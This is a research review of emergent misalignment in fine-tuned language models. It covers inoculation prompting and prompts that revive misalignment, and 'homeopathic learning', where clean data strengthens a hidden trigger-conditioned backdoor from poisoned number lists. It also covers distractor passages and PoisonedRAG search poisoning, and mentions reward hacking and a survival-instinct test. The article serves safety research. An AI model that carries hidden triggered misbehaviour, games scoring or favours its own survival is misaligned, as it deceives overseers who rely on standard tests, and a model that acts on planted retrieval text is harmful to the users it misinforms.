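Fine-tuning often makes a model's answers less coherent, and some garbled answers look malicious to a judge. This is the main reason to doubt that ordinary human mistakes cause emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written data that included vulnerable code from public projects and wrong answers to maths problems. Some models had moderate to high misalignment scores but were also highly incoherent. Among models with few incoherent answers, misalignment was below 1 percent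 for every dataset.

Other signs suggested a different effect. Good human data produced nearly as much apparent misalignment as bad data, and the toxic persona feature was not very active. Training on human answers that GPT-4o had lightly rewritten caused less incoherence and less misalignment. The original answers may therefore have caused problems because they were unlike anything GPT-4o would write, rather than because they were wrong.

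Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues got a different result with human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Both the most upvoted and the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment in their open models, and the downvoted ones caused more. Errors in the downvoted answers could explain the difference, but the effect of the upvoted answers shows that a large part of the total misalignment has another cause.

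Even harmless but unusual data can produce a measurable rate of misaligned answers. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on unpopular tastes in art and music, and separately on crude answers about bodily functions. They counted 5.88 and 4.52 percent of the coherent answers as misaligned, respectively. Both rates exceed the 4.0 percent that Nghiem and colleagues measured after training a model of the same size on insecure code. A rate of around 5 percent therefore means little without a control trained on harmless data that is equally unfamiliar to the model.

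The choice of judge also adds uncertainty. When Gupta and colleagues rescored identical answers with different judges and cut-off rules, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent. Such scoring differences can't easily explain the large effects of bad advice. In the tests by Domingues and colleagues, fine-tuning on bad answers made all eight models at least slightly less coherent on average, but control models trained on good answers to the same questions showed almost no change.

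### Reversal with a few good examples

Emergent misalignment can be as easy to remove as to cause. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, and retrained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, its misalignment score had fallen to 0.1 percent, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Retraining on correct health advice lowered the score to 0.5 percent in the same number of steps, but left the model more likely to write insecure code than retraining on secure code did. Good examples from another subject seem to suppress the broad misconduct without fully removing the narrow behaviour that the model first learned.

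Even fewer examples can change whether a model obeys harmful requests. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) restored the safety of five fine-tuned models by training them for a few passes on a single safety example, regardless of how many harmful examples had caused the damage. They attribute this to the required change being simple. It lies along only a few directions in the space of the weights, so one example can be enough to move training in roughly the right direction.

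Some rapid reversals have a more trivial cause, which is a difference in length between the old and new examples. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and a second round of risky advice did not misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team matched their lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model a second time. The team used one model and mainly one dataset, so their result does not overturn the GPT-4o result, but it shows that a model can respond to the style of new examples as well as to their content.

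## Why adding clean examples can hide or strengthen the effect

A few good examples can reverse emergent misalignment, and adding plenty of good data to a suspect dataset works well as a safeguard on standard tests. But the model can still be misaligned when a prompt contains a cue that those tests lack. Adding clean examples can also make the problem worse, because some bad examples have almost no effect without them.

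### Dilution and conditional misalignment

Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with helpful answers to ordinary chat prompts and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixtures. They asked each model eight open questions, first on their own and then with a system prompt containing instructions to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. The system prompt contained no harmful request, but it made the questions look slightly like the coding tasks in the training data.

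| Model | Insecure code in the mix | Misaligned, plain questions | Misaligned, Python prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Dilution seems to have worked on plain questions. With the Python prompt, however, cutting the share of insecure code from 90 to 20 percent lowered GPT-4o's misalignment rate by less than three percentage points, and even a mix with 5 percent insecure code left some misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment because it appears only when the prompt resembles the bad training examples. With such prompts, the models gave misaligned answers on subjects unrelated to code, as in ordinary emergent misalignment.

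Telling GPT-4o that the user was a professional Python programmer also raised the rate, though by less than a code template did. In DeepSeek-V3.1 fine-tuned on bad security advice mixed with helpful chat, a request to explain things to a complete beginner was enough to trigger the effect.

Chat and insecure code differ in many ways, so the team also tried clean data that closely resembled the bad data. They built recipe datasets in which only the fish and seafood dishes contained something poisonous, such as oleander leaves. When these dishes made up 20 percent of the recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the plain questions, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3 percent when the user wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry. GPT-4.1, by contrast, gave misaligned answers to some plain questions, even when only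 10 percent of the recipes were poisonous.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that training on bad examples changes a model's behaviour both by default and in contexts that resemble those examples. Helpful chat examples counteract the change in default behaviour, but they do little to counteract the change in coding contexts because they rarely contain requests for Python strings.

Clean data seems to remove more of the misalignment when it comes after the bad data than when the two are mixed. GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 examples of helpful chat gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions. With the Python prompt, 0.41 percent of its answers were misaligned, or about one in 240. Insecure code made up more than a third of the training examples, and a mixture with that share would probably have left a rate above 22 percent. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned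 answers with the same prompt, so the remaining misalignment was real.

Dubiński and colleagues report that Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found much more misalignment left over in a realistic setting. MacDiarmid's team studied models that had become misaligned by learning reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained on tests in which the model acted as an agent.

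### Inoculation prompting

Developers can also use inoculation prompting, which adds a request for the bad behaviour to the prompts in bad examples, so that the model does not learn that behaviour as its default. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) give the example of code that cheats on its tests. The training prompts tell the model to hard-code a solution that passes the tests, and developers leave that instruction out when the model is in use. One explanation is that the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, so training does less to change how the model behaves without it.

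In four fine-tuning settings, Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made models learn less of the unwanted behaviour without greatly reducing how well they learned useful skills. This matters most when the same examples teach both, such as well-documented code with a security hole, because filtering out those examples would also remove the useful material. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, inoculation cut emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent. Anthropic has started using it to train Claude.

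However, the added instruction can become a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The misalignment later returned under that prompt, and also under harmless ones such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The misalignment rate reached 31 percent under some prompts. The harmless prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

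In another test, the team inoculated GPT-4.1 against the persona it learns from harmless facts about Adolf Hitler. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31 percent of answers when the prompt used the format of the training examples. The inoculation prompt, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", largely suppressed this in nine of ten models. When the team used the same prompt in testing, those nine models called themselves Hitler nearly every time. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back.

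These results depend heavily on the wording. With a different inoculation prompt, about answering like a well-known person from the twentieth century, only close paraphrases of the prompt revived the persona. Some prompts also bring out the persona in models that never had an inoculation prompt. In those models, "When roleplaying, be funny!" raised the rate from 31 to 69 percent.

Who wrote the training answers also matters. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt that asked for wrong answers. When another model had written the training answers, 21.6 percent of GPT-4.1's answers to the open questions were misaligned once the prompt was restored. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the rate was 11.6 percent, and prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt had no effect. In DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning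 in the training examples lowered the rate from 18.4 to 3.1 percent. Both findings may help to explain why inoculation worked well at Anthropic, because models write their own answers in reinforcement learning, and MacDiarmid and colleagues' models also reasoned before answering. But the tests at Anthropic did not restore the inoculation prompt, so they could have missed conditional misalignment.

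The wording of a prompt only imperfectly predicts whether it will act as a trigger. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on five kinds of harmful advice with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2 percent of the time with no system prompt and 48.1 percent of the time with this inoculation prompt. For each of many other prompts, the team measured how similar the model's activations just before answering were to its average activations on the training prompts. This similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the misalignment rate, compared with 0.67 for text similarity. The team did not test whether changing the activations would change the behaviour.

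Inventing a new word for the inoculation prompt does not solve the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that misalignment rose with every tested prompt containing the special token that had marked bad data in training. Negating the prompt or replacing the token with English synonyms often raised misalignment too, though the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs.

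Part of inoculation's apparent benefit may not come from asking for the bad behaviour. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* compares inoculation prompts with irrelevant ones, such as a fact about the rotation of Venus, in seven settings. In some settings, a fixed irrelevant prompt during training also kept traits from appearing when the prompt was absent. Using thousands of paraphrases of the inoculation prompt weakened this effect, but often brought back unwanted traits along with the wanted ones. The evidence is mixed, since irrelevant prompts made traits spread more widely in one setting. Each data point also comes from a single training run.

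### Poison that needs clean data

In all these experiments, the bad examples could change the model without help from clean data. The clearest exceptions come from subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through training data with no visible sign of it. *Subliminal Learning* (Willison, 2025) describes how, in the original example, a "teacher" model with a preference for owls continued lists of numbers. After fine-tuning on those lists, GPT-4.1, the "student", named the owl as its favourite animal instead of the dolphin. The effect requires the teacher and student to start from the same model, which suggests that the lists carry statistical traces specific to that model.

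Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, added a trigger to this kind of experiment. To make the poisoned examples, they told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue number lists for a user called Michael. The same model, without the German instruction, wrote clean lists for users with other names or no name. They kept only correctly formatted lists, so the training data contained no German words, and removed numbers with strong associations, such as 666. They then fine-tuned fresh copies of Qwen3-8B on the lists and asked them ordinary questions.

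A student model trained on 5,000 poisoned lists never answered in German. When Clarke and colleagues added 100,000 clean lists to the same 5,000, a student trained on the mix answered Michael in German 72.0 percent of the time and never answered anyone else in German. They call this homeopathic learning, after the belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

The team also kept the dataset at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. The German rate was zero when all the lists were clean or all were poisoned, and it peaked at 58.7 percent when 30 percent were poisoned. In a second set of runs, the rate with 30 percent poisoned was only 36.7 percent, and the peak came with 35 percent poisoned, so the exact height and position of the peak are uncertain.

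Adding clean lists also lengthens training, but the extra steps alone do not seem to explain the effect. A student trained on only the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture still gave no German answers. Training on 100,000 different poisoned lists for almost as many steps produced at most 4.0 percent German answers. The team ran this control only for the largest mixture.

### The same effect in other tasks

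Homeopathic learning also occurs without subliminal learning. The table compares results when the trigger was present.

| Unwanted behaviour | Poisoned data alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in German after training on number lists | 0% (5,000 examples) | 72.0% (100,000 clean examples added) |
| Nineteenth-century persona after training on bird names | 8.1% (600 examples) | 71.9% (20,000 clean examples added) |
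| Misaligned answers after training on reward hacking | 6.7% (970 examples) | 15.7% (194 poisoned and 776 clean examples) |
| Classifying an image of another digit as 7 | 9.8% (500 poisoned images) | 60.5% (9,000 clean images added) |

In the bird experiment, the poisoned examples gave Michael bird names that have fallen out of use since 1838, while the clean examples gave other users names from the same book that are still current. The rates in the table overstate how often a full persona appeared, because the model judge was lenient. When a person checked 220 answers that the judge had flagged in related runs, only 55.5 percent showed a coherent nineteenth-century persona.

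The reward-hacking experiment is the most relevant to safety. Each poisoned example combined an inoculation prompt with an answer that gamed the stated scoring rule on a minor task, such as defining a term using as many keywords as possible. The clean examples were Qwen3-8B's own answers to similar tasks under a normal assistant prompt. All datasets were the same size, and every model trained for the same number of steps. With the inoculation prompt, the model trained on the mixture gave more than twice as many misaligned answers as the model trained only on poisoned data, although the mixture contained a fifth as many poisoned examples. With the normal prompt, its rate of misaligned answers was 4.5 percent, close to the original model's 4.3 percent. A developer who tested the suspect examples on their own would therefore have found little wrong with them.

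The digit experiment used a small image classifier instead of a language model. The poisoned images showed the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the label 7. The classifier learned to label patched images of those digits as 7 with or without clean data. The team never poisoned 5, 6, 8 or 9, and the patch usually made the classifier label these digits as 7 only when the training data included correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch. When the team instead added the same number of extra images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the rate of this error fell to 6.2 percent.

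### When clean data strengthens poison

The effect requires the trigger. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from every prompt in the number experiment, the German rate fell to zero in all nine settings they tested, including some where it had exceeded 90 percent.

The effect is also stronger when the clean data resembles the poison. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers brought the German rate to zero. Replacing half of them only lowered it from 33.6 percent to 28.4 or 10.4 percent, depending on who had written the answers. In the reward-hacking experiment, general instruction data raised misalignment slightly, to 9.7 percent, while closely matched clean data raised it to 15.7 percent.

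The effect also requires a minimum number of poisoned lists. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned lists never produced German answers, whereas 500 gave a rate of 18.0 percent at the end of training and 1,500 gave 70.0 percent. The minimum depends on the batch size and is roughly the number needed for each batch to contain one poisoned example on average. With only 500 poisoned lists, adding more clean ones eventually weakened the effect again. Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor did not have this limit, since it worked with a few hundred documents spread over a huge number of batches. The traces in number lists may be too weak to survive so much training between poisoned examples.

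Finally, enough poisoned data can change a model's behaviour without any clean data. Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model, began to answer Michael in German after training on about 50,000 poisoned lists alone. Clean data therefore makes a difference only within a certain range of amounts of poisoned data, though for Qwen3-8B that range was wide, from about 500 poisoned lists to more than 100,000.

### A regression account

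Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, a method that predicts a number from a weighted sum of features while keeping the weights small. Here the number is the strength of the trait, such as a tendency to speak German. One feature represents the training task and the other represents the trigger. Ridge regression minimises

sum of squared errors + λ × (task weight² + trigger weight²),

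where the penalty λ stands for the tendency of fine-tuning to stay close to the original model.

Suppose that the task feature has a value of 3 and the trigger feature a value of 1, because a model represents a whole task more strongly than a name. Let λ be 1, and take 100 poisoned rows, each with both features and a trait strength of 1. The weights must satisfy roughly

3 × task weight + trigger weight = 1.

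Many pairs of weights do so. Using the trigger alone requires a trigger weight of 1, which gives a penalty of 1. The smallest penalty is 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10, from a task weight of 0.3 and a trigger weight of 0.1. The regression therefore attributes nine-tenths of the trait to the task. An ordinary question from Michael contains the trigger but not the task, so the predicted trait is only 0.10.

We then add ten clean rows, which have the task feature but no trigger and no trait. The old weights predict a trait value of 0.9 for each, giving a squared error of 0.81 per row and 8.1 in total. Predicting the trait from the trigger instead adds much less than that to the loss, so the trigger weight rises to 0.90.

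| Clean rows added to 100 poisoned rows | Trigger weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| Unlimited | 0.99 |

The full model gives the share of the trait that the regression attributes to the trigger as

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The constants a and c are λ divided by the square of the task feature and of the trigger feature, so they are 1/9 and 1 in the example above. The number q measures how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. The formula follows from setting the slopes of the ridge expression to zero. If the trigger accounts for L of the trait, the task accounts for cL/(a + q·n_c) and an unexplained remainder for cL/n_p, and these three parts must add up to 1.

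With q = 1, the formula reproduces every value in the table. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative constants, a = 50 and c = 1,500, it gives a trigger share of 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 0.76 when 100,000 clean examples are added. That resembles the measured rise from 0 to 72 percent. However, the team did not estimate the constants from data, and the formula gives the share of a trait rather than the rate of German answers, so the shape of the curve is better evidence than its height.

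The formula also accounts for the other conditions. Unrelated clean data has q = 0, so it changes nothing. L cannot exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p) however much clean data there is, so it stays low when there are few poisoned examples. This limit depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share, as in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments. However, nobody has tested homeopathic learning in pretraining.

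Measurements of the students' activations agree with this account. In a student trained only on poisoned lists, every name shifted the activations slightly in the direction that a German instruction produces. In a student trained on the mixture, the name Michael shifted them about six times as far in that direction, while other names hardly shifted them that way.

However, the regression does not match several of the results. It predicts that poisoned data alone has almost no effect, whatever the amount, but 50,000 poisoned lists were enough to produce the effect in Gemma. It does not model batches, so it cannot explain why too much clean data weakens the effect of a small amount of poisoned data. It also predicts that the effect is strongest when the poisoned share is √q/(1 + √q), which is one half when the clean task is the same as the poisoned one (q = 1). The effect actually peaked at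 30 or 35 percent for the number lists and at between 2 and 15 percent for the bird names. A peak at 30 percent would require a q of about 0.18, which is surprisingly low for clean prompts that were almost identical to the poisoned ones. Clarke and colleagues call the account a simplified hypothesis.

### Clean examples with and without the trigger

The regression suggests that clean examples without the trigger should shift the trait onto the trigger, while clean examples with the trigger should weaken the link between them. If half of the rows that contain both features lack the trait, the trigger's share is also halved.

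Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) found almost exactly this proportional fall in *Don't Inoculate Everything*. They ran six experiments on five models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. In their datasets, 95 percent of the examples combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one, such as technical language with harmful financial advice. When they replaced up to half of the bad answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones, the unwanted trait weakened under that prompt roughly in proportion to the share replaced.

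In one set of experiments, the clean 5 percent of each dataset was repeated until it made up a quarter of the training data. These clean examples were paired with varied ordinary prompts, while the other examples kept the inoculation prompt, which asks for the unwanted trait. Compared with standard inoculation, the models showed the unwanted trait less often under prompts that did not ask for it, and they kept more of the wanted trait. Repeating the same clean examples under the inoculation prompt helped less, so the prompts mattered as well as the repetition. The method is sensitive to sorting errors, because a bad example mistaken for a clean one teaches the model to misbehave under ordinary prompts.

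Other methods target the trigger. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) trains an inoculated model to give its normal answers even when the inoculation prompt is present. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the prompt with added weights that developers remove before release, so users cannot restore their effect with a phrase.

### Triggers that work without clean data

Misalignment can become tied to a trigger without any clean data. The models that Saxena trained only on harmful medical advice were almost never misaligned unless the prompt repeated the formatting request from their training. Saxena calls this semantic containment, because the trigger's meaning seemed to matter more than its exact wording. In the Qwen model, the original request gave a misalignment rate of 21.8 percent, and two rephrased versions gave 11.2 and 10.0 percent. After training with a request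 to begin answers with "it looks like a duck", asking for "it quacks like a duck" triggered misalignment more often than the original phrase did.

Saxena concludes that mixing in benign data plays no role in confining misalignment. Adding benign medical advice barely changed the results, but the dataset had only 423 benign examples to 1,247 harmful ones, far less dilution than Clarke and colleagues used. Confinement was also incomplete for other subjects. After training on risky financial advice alone, the three models gave misaligned answers 6.25 to 16.25 percent of the time without the trigger, and 21.25 to 40.0 percent of the time with it.

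The strength of the poison probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Harmful advice openly shows the model what to imitate, whereas number lists carry only faint traces of a trait. Clarke and colleagues also tested risky financial advice and found no homeopathic learning. When every training example included the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt and there was no clean data, 200 or more pieces of bad advice were enough to make Qwen3-8B strongly misaligned under that prompt. In a run with 6,000 examples, the misalignment rate was 53.4 percent with the prompt and 11.3 percent without it. Models trained on the same advice without the prompt had a rate of 54.0 percent, so the trigger confined most of the misalignment to responses given under the prompt, even without clean data.

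The kind of trigger may matter too. A request for special formatting changes the form of every answer, so a model may represent it much more strongly than a user's first name. In the regression with no clean data, the trigger feature receives half of the trait when it is as large as the task feature, but a tenth when the task feature is three times as large. The experiments with irrelevant prompts suggest that a fixed phrase in every training example can sometimes confine a trait on its own.

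This kind of confinement is fragile, however. When Clarke and colleagues raised the learning rate, training with the inoculation prompt no longer limited the misalignment to answers given with that prompt. Adding 30,000 general instruction examples without the prompt restored the limit. With 1,500 pieces of bad advice in the mixture, about half of the answers were misaligned when the prompt was present. Without it, the rate was between 3.3 and 5.4 percent, close to the original model's 4.8 percent.

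## How irrelevant or false passages in the context cause wrong answers

Passages in the context that are irrelevant to the question or misleading can also cause wrong answers. Such a passage is called a distractor, and an example is a search result about the wrong person.

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested seven reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Their benchmark, NoisyBench, adds distractors to 11 existing tests of answering from documents, reasoning, alignment and tool use. Each of its 2,766 questions comes once without a distractor and once with each of three kinds:

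- *Random documents* are about unrelated subjects.
- *Random chats* are other people's conversations with a chatbot.
- *Lookalikes*, which the team calls hard negatives, resemble the question but contain nothing that helps to answer it.

The table shows how far each model's average score fell, as a percentage of its score without distractors. The last column gives the lookalike result recalculated with an ordinary average.

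| Model | Random documents | Random chats | Lookalikes | Lookalikes, ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.0% | 19.6% | 38.3% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.6% | 19.3% | 35.4% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.3% | 17.9% | 34.2% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15.1% | 23.8% | 30.3% | 21% |
| Qwen3-30B | 15.2% | 16.1% | 40.5% | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6% | 20.4% | 43.9% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 64.2% | 29.2% | 80.6% | 45% |

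Lee and colleagues averaged scores using the harmonic mean, which is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals. One score near zero pulls this mean down sharply. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on a customer-service test fell from 10.2 to 0.8 percent, which accounts for most of the 80.6 percent drop in its mean. The tool-use tests also had a stricter scoring rule, counting a task only if every allowed try succeeded, while the other tests required just one success.

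Lookalike distractors lowered scores the most for every model under either average. Length cannot explain this, because random chats were the longest kind of distractor and did less harm. Most distractors were longer than 12,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score without distractors but lost more than gpt-oss-120b when lookalikes were present, so a high score without distractors did not guarantee robustness.

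### Lower scores on bias tests

In Lee and colleagues' tests on BBQ, which measures social bias, lookalikes lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 94.0 to 60.5 percent and DeepSeek-R1's from 93.0 to 33.7 percent. Random documents lowered the scores much less, to 90.0 and 87.0 percent. Lee and colleagues conclude that even random text can get past a model's safeguards and cause a form of emergent misalignment, but their main evidence is the larger drops caused by lookalikes.

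A low score with lookalikes is also hard to interpret. In one question, two parents refuse to sign a school permission slip, and the model has to say which of them strictly obeys their husband. The right answer is that there is not enough information. The lookalike contained more stories about the same parents, and the model chose the mother because she accepted her husband's view in one of those stories. It treated an irrelevant story as evidence, which is a reading error and not obviously a sign of prejudice.

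Some failures with random text look like bias. After one random document, a model guessed that a lawyer had done better at school than a bartender, and its written reasoning referred to stereotypes. However, random documents lowered the BBQ score by only 2 to 8 points in five of the seven models, and by 20 and 28 points in the two smallest.

Other safety tests gave mixed results. When models were given harmful requests disguised to get past their safeguards, random documents raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate from 38.1 to 49.0 percent but lowered gpt-oss-120b's from 82.3 to 75.9 percent. If distractors made models generally misaligned, both rates should have fallen. The strongest remaining evidence of misalignment is a test of survival instinct, on which random chats lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 84.4 to 53.7 percent. That drop could mean either that the model favoured its own survival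 or that it lost track of the question.

### Distractors that do little harm

Two later benchmarks found much smaller effects in some models. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) gave 16 open models a chain of four rules, such as "if A then B", along with up to 128 unrelated rules. Nine models still scored at least 95 percent with 128 unrelated rules, and at least six of them made no mistakes.

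This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. Each condition had only 20 trials, so a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of about 84 percent. The correct answer was also "True" every time, so a model that always answered "True" would have scored 100 percent. Some of the models may have nearly done this, because they also answered "True" when the rules contradicted one another.

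Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QMFOL*, avoided this problem by using logic puzzles whose answers could be true, false or unknown. Their distractors were extra rules that shared terms with the real ones but did not affect the answer. Each accuracy figure below comes from 576 puzzles.

| Model | No extra rules | 20 extra rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 98.1% | 96.4% |
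| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 68.1% | 54.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 92.4% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, without reasoning | 87.7% | 66.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 85.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 76.7% | 50.3% |

The best models of early 2026 lost very little, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, also a recent model, lost more than nine points. The puzzles averaged about 860 tokens, much shorter than the documents in NoisyBench, so the results do not show how the same models would handle a long, misleading document.

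Zheng and colleagues also checked whether the extra length caused the errors. Twenty extra rules, which add about 600 tokens to a puzzle, lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 26 points. Adding 600 tokens of neutral filler instead lowered it by only about one point.

### What makes a distractor harmful

A distractor's similarity to the question seems to matter most. Lee and colleagues found that as similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models wrote longer reasoning. They suggest that the models use this reasoning to check whether the distractor is relevant. A rule that shares a term with the question might be a necessary step, so it is harder to dismiss than a passage about another subject.

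Irrelevant details are most harmful when they could plausibly belong in the calculation. In *†DAGGER*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026) added three kinds of irrelevant detail to school maths problems in Bangla. For example, if a problem asked how many apples a girl had left, the detail could be a neighbour's apples, the weight of the girl's apples, or a purchase she planned and then cancelled.

When irrelevant details were added to maths problems in Bangla, quantities that belonged to someone or something else led to the highest error rates, at 46 to 94 percent across types of model. Error rates were 24 to 81 percent with irrelevant properties and 27 to 86 percent with events that had no effect. The accuracy of the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, fell from 53.7 to 13.0 percent on one set of problems. Two reasoning models lost 14 to 20 percentage points, and their answers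 became almost twice as long. All the models compared had at most 12 billion parameters, and they may have been trained on less maths in Bangla than in English.

A false statement that contradicts the rest of the context can do still more harm. Islam and colleagues added a rule that contradicted a middle step of a five-step chain, and counted "Indeterminate" as the correct answer because the rules now conflicted. The seven models without a reasoning mode almost never gave that answer, while the best reasoning models gave it about 73 percent of the time. But the prompt did not tell the models to answer "Indeterminate" when rules conflicted, so some of the other answers may reflect a different interpretation of the instruction rather than a failure to detect the conflict.

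The effect of a passage's position varies. In Lee and colleagues' tests, random chats lowered scores most when they came after the question, because models tended to respond to the last message. The team recommends putting the question at the end of the context, although documents placed before the question also lowered scores. In the contradiction test, four small reasoning models noticed the false rule more often when it came last, but two larger ones noticed it more often when it came first.

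### Planted passages in search results

Many systems answer questions by searching a collection of documents and putting the best matches into the context, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. To change an answer, an attacker only needs to plant documents that outrank the honest ones in one search, even if the honest ones outnumber them in the collection.

In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Wei Zou and colleagues planted five texts per target question in collections of millions of texts, and the systems searching these collections gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90 percent of the time. Each planted text had to resemble the question closely enough for the search to find it, and it also had to state the false answer convincingly. The search in their main tests returned five passages, so all of them could be planted texts. However, the attack needs a separate set of texts for each question,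 and the models they tested are now old.

Retrieved documents can cause wrong answers even when nobody designed them to deceive. Two of the NoisyBench tests require a model to combine facts from several documents, and their lookalike documents came from the original tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 84.0 to 33.0 percent on one and from 87.3 to 37.4 percent on the other. The size of the drop depended heavily on the model. On the first test, gpt-oss-120b's score fell only from 77.0 to 72.4 percent.

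DuckDuckGo's false summary about Donald Trump's death shows that even answers about a famous subject can be corrupted. Answers about obscure subjects are probably easier to corrupt, because a planted page about them has little competition in the search results.

### How models repair damaged text

Many kinds of damage to the wording of a prompt affect models' answers much less. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) deleted words, replaced them, scrambled their letters or inserted irrelevant sentences, but kept the information needed for the answer. They tested five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on science, common-sense and reading questions.

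Deleting and replacing words did the most harm, scrambling spelling did less, and adding irrelevant sentences did the least. This is likely because the surrounding words usually reveal what a misspelled word should be, but a deleted word leaves fewer clues. Irrelevant sentences leave the original text intact. The models were most fragile when they had to find a fact in a passage.

To find where the repair happens, the team ran a model on a damaged prompt, replaced some of its activations with those from a run on the undamaged version, and measured how much the correct answer's score changed. In the early layers, the effect was largest at the positions of the damaged words. In later layers, it shifted to the undamaged words and finally to the last position, where the model predicts its answer. Information that helps to repair the prompt therefore seems to spread from the damaged words to the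 rest of the text and then collect at the last position.

Models can learn to handle damaged text without being trained on it. Garg and Beck trained a small model only on clean number sequences, such as 2, 4, 6, 8, and it still continued about half of the test sequences correctly when 40 percent of the numbers were wrong or missing. Switching off all the attention heads in any one layer made little difference on average, so this ability does not seem to depend on a single component.

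A simple classifier can partly predict which repairs will fail from the activations in a pretrained model's first layer. Given one prompt that would fail and one that would succeed, it gave the failing prompt a higher risk score about 78 percent of the time. The tenth of prompts with the highest risk scores contained between 16 and 33 percent of all failures, depending on the model. Flagging these prompts could help a system decide which answers to check, but it would miss most failures.

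A model can repair damaged text when it has enough undamaged text to work from and the damage is inconsistent with that text. A plausible false statement may fit the text around it, leaving the model no sign that it needs correcting.

### Agents and longer reasoning

Access to tools can make distractors more harmful. Lee and colleagues compared reasoning models on their own with agents that used the same models and could also run searches and calculations. The agents did better than the models alone when there were no distractors, but worse with all three kinds. The team suggests that agents rely too much on tool results and carry mistaken conclusions from one step to the next. A misleading passage can also lead to further searches, which bring in more irrelevant text.

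Longer reasoning also went with lower accuracy on every test when lookalike distractors were present. The team measured this by collecting five answers to each question and sorting them by length. Without distractors, longer answers were more accurate on some tests and less accurate on others.

Reasoning itself may not cause the errors. A model may write more because it has already gone wrong and is struggling to find an answer. In Zheng and colleagues' puzzles, turning on reasoning cut GPT-5.4's loss from 13 points to 2 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 22 points to 3. Reasoning seems to help overall, even if an unusually long answer to a particular question is a warning sign.

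### A model's own earlier mistakes

A model's own mistakes can also act as distractors. If a model has a constant chance p of completing each step correctly, its chance of completing t steps without a mistake is p^t. The number of steps it can complete half the time is then

ln(0.5) / ln(p),

which is about 69 when p is 0.99. But Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that accuracy per step falls during a long task, so models do worse than this formula predicts.

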